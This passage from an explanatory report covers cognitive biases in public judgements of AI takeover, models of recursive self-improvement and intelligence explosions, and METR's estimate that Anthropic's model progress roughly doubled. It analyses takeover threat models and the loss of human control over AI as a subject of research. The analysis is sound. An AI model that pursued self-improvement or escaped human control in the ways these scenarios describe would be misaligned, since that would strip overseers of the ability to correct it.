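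Many people can recall several films about machines seizing power, but a film about gradual change, such as banks slowly handing their lending decisions to AI, would be hard to sell. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that the thought experiments in popular books make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

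Few studies have directly tested the effect of availability on views of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned Americans before and after they read a set of articles. The 97 who read warnings of catastrophe, including a comparison with nuclear weapons, changed their views of AI substantially. This is consistent with availability, but the articles also contained arguments and expert opinions, which could reasonably persuade a reader. To isolate availability, an experiment would have to vary how easily people can picture a takeover while giving them the same reasons to expect one.

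People also often judge a story more likely when it has more detail, although an added detail can never make it more likely to be true. This error is known as the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Some critics reply that people may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist.

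That objection applies less to another test in the same study, in which separate groups, mostly professional forecasters, judged different events. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in the following year. The other gave a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would also break off relations. The invasion made the break easier to explain, so the narrower event seemed more than three times as likely.

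If a takeover story needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵), even if every step sounds natural. But judging the whole by the chance of each part can also make people underrate a takeover in general. If five independent routes to it each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred a bet that needed seven successes in a row, with a 48% chance, to a simple bet at 50%. Most also preferred the simple bet to one that needed at least one success in seven tries, which had a 52% chance. Yudkowsky made the related point that lawyers argue for one specific story of a murder, even when several alternatives would together be more probable, because a list of possibilities sounds weak.

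No published experiment seems to have tested whether people find a detailed takeover story more likely than the bare claim that AI will take control. The closest is the Clearer Thinking study, in which longer descriptions made no clear difference to how concerned people were. But people can worry more about something without thinking it more probable.

### Dread of a single catastrophe

People tend to fear a hazard that could kill many at once more than one that kills steadily. In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, while a panel of risk experts ranked it twentieth. Yet both lay groups thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They were thinking about a possible disaster and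 a danger they could neither see nor control.

Most of the evidence on AI suggests that people fear unemployment more than a takeover, even though a takeover has all the features that produced dread in those studies and so should frighten them more. In the British survey, more people were concerned about being replaced than about an uprising, although the average scores were equal. The Zurich headline experiments also suggest this. Their published report, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, includes a factor analysis of the answers, which found that people treat existential and immediate risks as distinct.

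Dread may also make people avoid the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on terror management, the theory that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them or clinging to what they already believe. They suggest that blunt extinction warnings trigger this response. If they are right, people could find a takeover easy to imagine and still rank it below ordinary worries in a survey.

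### One agent where many institutions act

People readily see intentions behind events. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid. Hanson described a related habit in a 2008 post called "The Bad Guy Bias" and applied it to AI. He argued that people focus more on harm that somebody causes deliberately, so they will worry too much about evil alien intentions and too little about unintended catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that people kept asking him about terrorists who might build an AI, when his own concern was well-meaning projects that go wrong.

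Experimenters have tested this tendency on AI more directly than the other causes. Pauketat and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people, who read about an AI described as autonomous, as sentient (able to feel), as both or as neither. Describing it as autonomous increased the threat people saw in AI more than describing it as sentient did, but it did not change the policies they supported. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues similarly found that people who saw AI as more autonomous also saw it as more threatening and were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories about it.

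Human-sounding language alone seems to have little effect on people's views of AI. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, most of the 815 participants read one of two versions of a neutral article about language models or recommendation systems. One version included the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made no substantial difference to participants' views, including on whether humans might lose control of AI. The experiment tested only a single reading session, so years of such language could still have an effect.

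Finding autonomous AI more threatening may be reasonable, because a system that acts without supervision can do more damage before anyone notices, and by 2026 companies were selling AI agents that work alone for hours. In the specialists' takeover argument, an AI could harm people without malice, merely by pursuing some other goal. The habit of looking for a culprit better explains why people might overlook gradual loss of control, which has no single culprit. However, participants in the Clearer Thinking study worried about gradual loss of control at least as much as about superintelligence.

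### Why steady growth can look sudden

Suppose the share of office work that AI can do starts at 1% and doubles every four months. It reaches 100% after log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months. The share is only 8% after a year and 32% after 20 months, but it rises from 50% to 100% in the last four months. The growth rate never changes, yet someone who first pays attention in month 20 would see the share go from about a third to all of office work in roughly seven months.

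People are poor at anticipating exponential growth. When Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people in 1975 to extend exponential series, it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than 10% of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them first did not help. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, though they do not test for it in forecasts of AI.

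This bias therefore leads people to expect little change beforehand and, when a great deal happens, to remember it as a sudden jump. But people can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a curve will stay exponential. In the example, the share can't exceed 100%, and its growth would probably slow before then as AI reached tasks that are harder to automate.

### Habits that favour the gradual picture

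People who expect tomorrow to resemble today usually start from recent experience and adjust too little. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman showed how strongly a starting point can affect an estimate. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, who then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although everyone could see that the number was irrelevant. A 3% growth rate is a far more relevant starting point for economic forecasts, so it may be even harder to abandon if the conditions behind it change.

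AI researchers give inconsistent forecasts depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, 352 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. When the question was about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. One plausible explanation is that people who think of familiar jobs, such as surgeon or teacher, also think of the obstacles to automating them.

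Some people dismiss superintelligence because nobody has ever seen it. A 2013 post on the economics site Econlib predicted that any superintelligence would emerge gradually and in many places, and expressed surprise that Hanson even considered it plausible. One reason it gave was that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination. That rule is sound for most claims, but it would have ruled out every technology before it first appeared. Films can also encourage dismissal because, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, they make an AI takeover seem as fictional as a superhero villain.

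Yudkowsky also thought human timescales were misleading, because a week sounds short even though a two-gigahertz processor can carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in that time. He suggested that his thesis would sound less shocking if people expressed it in operations. This corrects an intuition about thinking speed, but it doesn't establish how much an AI could achieve in a week, because the speed of experiments and factories doesn't depend only on how fast the AI thinks.

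Both sides also choose the historical comparison that suits them, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". People who expect an intelligence explosion compare AI with the origin of human intelligence, while skeptics compare it with the panic over the Mayan calendar in 2012. He proposes working out what caused growth in each past case, then asking which of those causes would be present in AI.

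### Who benefits from the takeover story

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argues that talk of superintelligence serves the people who spread it. Company leaders who warn of a dangerous machine and then build it present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. The warnings help justify enormous investments and make ordinary regulation look trivial. Meanwhile, governments pay less attention to warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance or to biased policing software. He argues that commercial interests come first, and cites November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, but gave way after Microsoft and most of the staff backed him.

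AI companies do have a commercial motive to warn that their products might overpower humanity, because the warning also advertises how powerful the products are. But this motive explains only part of the idea's history. Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the research, which would ruin the companies said to profit from the idea. Companies can also gain from predictions of gradual change, because governments have less reason to intervene if the technology resembles earlier office software.

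The claim about distraction has mixed support. The Zurich experiments count against it for ordinary readers, but O'Sullivan is mainly concerned with governments. He cites the 2023 US executive order, which placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the priority O'Sullivan saw in it did not last. O'Sullivan also accepts that superintelligence theorists clarified questions about control and long-term risk.

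### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is treating a belief as false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene after a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because experiments support it, even though a daydream is poor evidence about molecules.

Where a belief came from can still affect how much it counts as evidence. Suppose films would have led people to expect a machine uprising whether or not one was coming. Their expectation is then no evidence either way. Someone who gave an uprising a 5% chance before learning what the public thinks should still give it 5% afterwards. They should not raise the estimate because many people expect an uprising, or lower it because the idea came from films.

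The same reasoning applies to specialists. In Field's survey, 15% of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term. One side could attribute this gap to indoctrination and the other to ignorance, but neither explanation would establish whether people can always turn off such an AI.

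The central claim of Good's argument is about engineering, so it doesn't matter that he wrote it during the Cold War or that Vinge, who popularised it, wrote novels. If a machine designs a slightly better machine, the next improvement might be easier to find, because the designer is now more capable, or harder, because the easiest improvements are already gone.

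## Whether AI that does AI research would improve at an accelerating rate

Most sudden scenarios depend on the feedback loop in Good's argument, now often called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each advance arrives sooner than the last. Good thought this would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why it might not. Even if AI did all AI research, progress would slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the automated workforce, or if research ran short of something AI could not supply.

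The quickest version of the loop needs no new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, calls it a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more or better chips, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools a model can use. Software is already improving quickly. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. The research group Epoch AI estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Eth and Davidson chose an estimate of six months, partly because Epoch's figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run.

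Automation would also add an enormous number of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on an AI research task lasting up to eight hours, so those computers could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models, but even a workforce a hundred times smaller would be far larger than the present one. Progress therefore seems likely to speed up for a time once AI can do the whole job, but it is less clear whether it would keep accelerating.

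### A model of the loop

Davidson and Thomas Houlden put this argument into equations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model starts when AI can do all AI research:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1 − β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1 − α)

L = dS

- S is the quality of AI software, and Ṡ is the rate at which it improves.
- R is research input. It combines L, the cognitive labour that goes into research, with C, the compute available for experiments, which stays fixed.
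- α is the weight of labour relative to compute, between 0 and 1.
- λ is the return to extra research effort at any one time. Below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others.
- β is how much harder improvements become to find as software advances.
- a, b, c and d are constants that set the starting pace.

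The third equation completes the feedback loop by making research labour proportional to software quality, since AI now does the research. For this to hold, Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled whenever an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

With C constant, the three equations together make the growth rate of software (Ṡ/S) proportional to S^(λα − β). Here λα is how strongly extra labour speeds up growth, and β is how strongly growth slows as ideas become harder to find. Each time software doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λα − β), so the time until the next doubling is multiplied by 2^(β − λα). That time shrinks only if λα is greater than β.

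The returns to software research, r, are the ratio of the two, λα/β. Writing p for λα, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, gives the rule that drives the whole model:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. When r equals 1, doublings take equal time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

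r is the number of times software doubles when the total research labour spent on it doubles. If r is 2, twice the labour makes software four times as good, which supplies four times the labour for the next round. If r is 0.5, twice the labour makes software only 1.4 times as good, and the workforce grows too slowly to keep up as the research gets harder.

### Following the doublings

Davidson and Houlden assume that software, in their units, has recently doubled every three months. Their median guess is that full automation would make this eight times faster, so the first doubling would take about 11.4 days. With p at their median of 0.3, each doubling then takes 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, times as long as the one before if r is 1.2, and 2^(0.075), or 1.053, times as long if r is 0.8.

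| Doubling | Length if r = 1.2 | Days elapsed | Length if r = 0.8 | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.4 days | 11 | 11.4 days | 11 |
| 2nd | 11.0 days | 22 | 12.0 days | 23 |
| 5th | 9.9 days | 53 | 14.0 days | 63 |
| 10th | 8.3 days | 98 | 18.2 days | 146 |
| 20th | 5.9 days | 167 | 30.6 days | 391 |

Twenty doublings, which make software about a million times better, would take five years at the old pace. They take five and a half months if r is 1.2 and about thirteen months if r is 0.8. With r at 0.8, progress slows throughout, but it is still nearly three times as fast as before automation when the twentieth doubling ends, and it doesn't fall back to the old pace until the fortieth. Over these twenty doublings, the initial speed-up matters more than r. Outside observers could see several years of progress in one year even if the feedback loop was too weak to make progress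 accelerate.

The table keeps r constant, but r must eventually fall because software on fixed hardware can improve only so far. In the simulations, r falls by the same amount at every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress slows from then on.

### Inputs, results and guesswork

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden ran the model repeatedly with values drawn at random from these ranges:

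| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r when AI first does all AI research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p, diminishing returns to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of getting at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of getting at least ten. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress within four months at about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means the progress made in a year at the recent pace, from software and compute together. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay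 on topic, from ChatGPT. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require either a radically new approach to AI or implausibly large efficiency gains.

These results depend heavily on judgement, as the median estimate for r shows. It starts from computer vision data, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. The estimate doubles this to 2.8, because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raises it to 4 for improvements made after training. It then falls to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer move to ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field advances. Each step has a reason, but several of the factors are guesses. Without the doubling for capability, and with all else unchanged, the result would be about 0.6.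 A separate check that counted only efficiency gains and made fewer corrections gave 1 to 2.

The other inputs are no more certain. For the initial speed-up, they imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers considered this scenario and expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times faster. For the limits on improvement, they start from a rough estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸. The gap is about four orders of magnitude, which they turn into a range of two to six. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude because human learning is far from ideal. For example, people see little data in a lifetime and spend much of that time on things unrelated to research.

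Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn of "garbage in, garbage out", and trust its results to at most one significant figure. The model doesn't describe how AI would find its improvements, and it leaves out the possibility of a new paradigm or a dead end. It assumes that nobody pauses the work for safety tests or legal advice. It also leaves out the compute that companies would probably keep adding, which makes its estimates cautious in that respect.

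Equations can make guesses like these look more certain than they are. The model draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives acceleration a 58% chance before the simulation begins. Its results therefore largely reflect the input ranges. The model is still useful because it shows which guesses matter, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and see how the results differ.

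People who agree that r is above 1 can still disagree about whether to expect an explosion or a long, gentle acceleration, because the pace also depends on λ, which measures how much research speeds up when more researchers are added. Chan and colleagues, who include both Eth and Davidson, use estimates of r that average about 1.4 and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. But the estimates behind this put λ at 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast. Most models assume that crowding keeps λ at 1 or below. With the same r but a λ of 0.3, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years.

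### Compute bottlenecks

AI researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments use compute. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute. Better ideas and more careful experiments could make up for some of the shortage, but people disagree about how much.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and no amount of labour can push the pace of research past a ceiling. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for research to keep speeding up. The equations above set σ at 1, where extra labour always helps, but by less and less.

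Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. An Epoch post with the same argument uses a figure of 0.7 for σ, taken from studies of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Davidson works out what this implies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If labour and compute have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. The pace would then decline because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

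Davidson doubts that estimates of σ from manufacturing apply to AI research. The manufacturing data cover about twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, but the argument extrapolates from them to changes of many orders of magnitude. The data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and estimates of σ are closer to 1. Automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

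Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms become more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and those need more compute as models grow. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is his best evidence, since it comes from AI itself. But total compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously in those years, so we can't infer from it what would happen if compute were fixed.

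The ceiling depends heavily on σ. It is about six times today's pace if σ is 0.7, about thirty times if σ is 0.83, and about a thousand times if σ is 0.91. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, Davidson finds a low ceiling implausible, so he thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow progress early on but could stop the explosion later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) by 100,000 within a year.

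Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ in AI research from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first analysis gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. Their second replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and gave a σ of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. Under their model, an explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as software advances, and human researchers alone would already be enough to cause one, which they find implausible.

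The data cannot show which analysis is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, it could badly distort the second result. The uncertainty within each analysis is also larger than the difference between 0.83 and 0.91, which is enough to raise the ceiling from thirtyfold to a thousandfold.

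Whether r is above 1 also depends on how compute is treated. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates, which Chan and colleagues rely on, leave compute out. Their central values for three fields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the plausible ranges are wide, and two of the three extend below 1. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving compute about two-thirds of the weight in research cuts r roughly threefold, to below 1. They want companies to run experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, instead of arguing from historical data.

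### Larger scale, better data and human tasks

Some algorithms bring large gains only when used with a great deal of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If so, some apparent progress in software depended on growing hardware and would stop if the hardware stopped growing.

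They illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or the compute itself, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100 units, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving them from 100 to a million adds nothing unless compute also increases. Davidson and Houlden's reduction of r from 3 to 1.7 allows for part of this effect, but not for gains in capability stopping completely.

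Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the current rate of progress. Models can partly replace it by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed, provided a computer can check the answers. This works well in mathematics and coding but less well in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

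In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers critics who raised the problem of data. He argues that AI research has plenty of measures a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he commissioned of pretraining between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did, but that the data improved mainly through better methods of filtering data and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work, so automated researchers could presumably do it too.

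Patel's evidence makes it more plausible that AI could keep improving at tasks whose results computers can check. It is weaker evidence that those gains would carry over to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely at first, with rapid advances in software and mathematics and slow ones in messier fields. They also expect growth to come in spurts. For example, if two stages of training each use half the compute, eliminating almost all the compute used by one only halves the total, and further progress then depends on improving the other stage.

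Tasks that only people can do set a similar limit. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly, while people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed. Research as a whole would go only ten times faster. If the human share fell to a hundredth, it could go a hundred times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how quickly that share shrinks, which the simplest models leave out because they start with full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models it explicitly, distinguishing AI improvements that produce more research from each unit of compute from those that reduce the share of tasks that need a human. More copies of the same AI still couldn't do the tasks it can't perform. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

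### The time each round takes

AI improves in rounds that each take time, whereas the equations treat improvement as continuous. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the consequences in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He describes a 1985 calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, they will then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. By this calculation, computers would be infinitely fast after four years.

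Capability could become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each round of improvement shrank towards zero quickly enough. If rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number fit into a given time, and capability stays finite however much each round adds. Training a new leading model currently takes about three months. Companies can improve an existing model faster, but Ord expects these quicker methods to run out of easy gains if nothing else changes. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over research from people, settle at a much faster but steady rate, and level off as it approached a limit.

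Ord's argument counts against the most extreme stories, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within hours. It is a weaker objection to Davidson and Houlden, whose model already includes a ceiling. Their results also hardly changed when they tested a version in which AI developers spend part of each software gain on shortening their training runs. But that version assumes developers can keep shortening the runs for as long as progress accelerates, which Ord questions. He adds that a tenfold speed-up without further acceleration would still bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

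He also warns against reading too much into the value of r at any one time. A value above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but how far the explosion would go depends on returns at capability levels nobody has reached. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

### Loops through chip design and chip production

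Improving software is the fastest of several ways AI could speed up its own development. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two others. AI could design better chips and better methods of making them, and AI-controlled robots could build more chip factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
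|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make a stock of new chips | About 65% | About 6 more |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 more, or 14 with solar power collected in space |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In chip technology, doubling all the inputs to research has historically led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar, although the figure for research labour alone would be lower. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output keeps pace with input even if the designs never improve, and any improvement pushes growth towards acceleration. Raw materials could run short, but innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Davidson and colleagues put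 the chance of acceleration at about 75% with software and chip technology combined, and about 90% when chip production is added. These figures are also judgements, and they exclude the effects of regulation and war.

An r below 1 for software would therefore delay an intelligence explosion but not rule one out. Progress might surge when AI took over software research, slow as the easy gains ran out, and speed up again years later as chips became better and more plentiful. AI's economic gains can also attract investment that feeds the loop, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this route to be slower than the software loop.

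Who gains power also partly depends on which feedback loop drives the acceleration. A software explosion could happen inside one company's existing data centres, most likely in the United States, with few outsiders aware of it. If better chips are necessary, the companies that make chips and chipmaking machines would also have influence, and many of these companies are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that needs new factories would favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, according to Davidson and colleagues. Mines, power stations and chip plants take years to build and are hard to hide, so other governments would have more time to notice and respond.

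## What has been measured so far about AI speeding up AI research

Models of an intelligence explosion usually start at the point where AI does all AI research. AI had not reached that point by autumn 2026, but it was already helping a great deal, and outside researchers had begun to measure how much. Their main estimate is that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate is uncertain, and most of the evidence behind it is not public.

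### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

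The team mainly measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
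|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making roughly two years of progress in one. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this figure because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so analysts have to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed before they can compare a gain at the top of the scale with one lower down. When the team changed that assumption, their estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions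 fitted the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists further reasons the estimate might be too high, including that Anthropic's models may have become overfitted to the tests. The estimate could also be too low, for example if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than METR thought.

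Unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), thinks the scores of Anthropic's newer internal models rule out the possibility that the company made one leap with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old trend. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that possibility. Internal models can also help build their successors while the public is still using the previous generation, so product launches are a poor guide to what is happening inside a company.

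### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, for example, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They think factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

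The 80% is a subjective estimate. According to EconoTimes, METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told the team that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

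AI was mostly helping people do research. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

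Employees report a far larger effect than the benchmark index shows. Brinsa describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions. In October, they estimated on average that the best internal model sped up their own work twelvefold. METR gave these answers little weight because people voted without much thought, and because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

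An earlier METR experiment shows why self-reports need checking. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up. That result is now out of date, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with METR's attempt to repeat the experiment. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably excluded the people it helped most. Others ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long a single task had taken.

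Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in a July entry in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what individual researchers could do.

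People also mean different things by "four times as productive". *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses a strict definition. A company gets a fourfold gain from AI if it would be equally happy to give up AI and have every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought a claimed fourfold gain from Mythos was very unlikely by that standard. A programmer who writes code ten times as fast but spends half the day on other things less than doubles their output.

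### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its broad conclusions and describe the kinds of missing evidence, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

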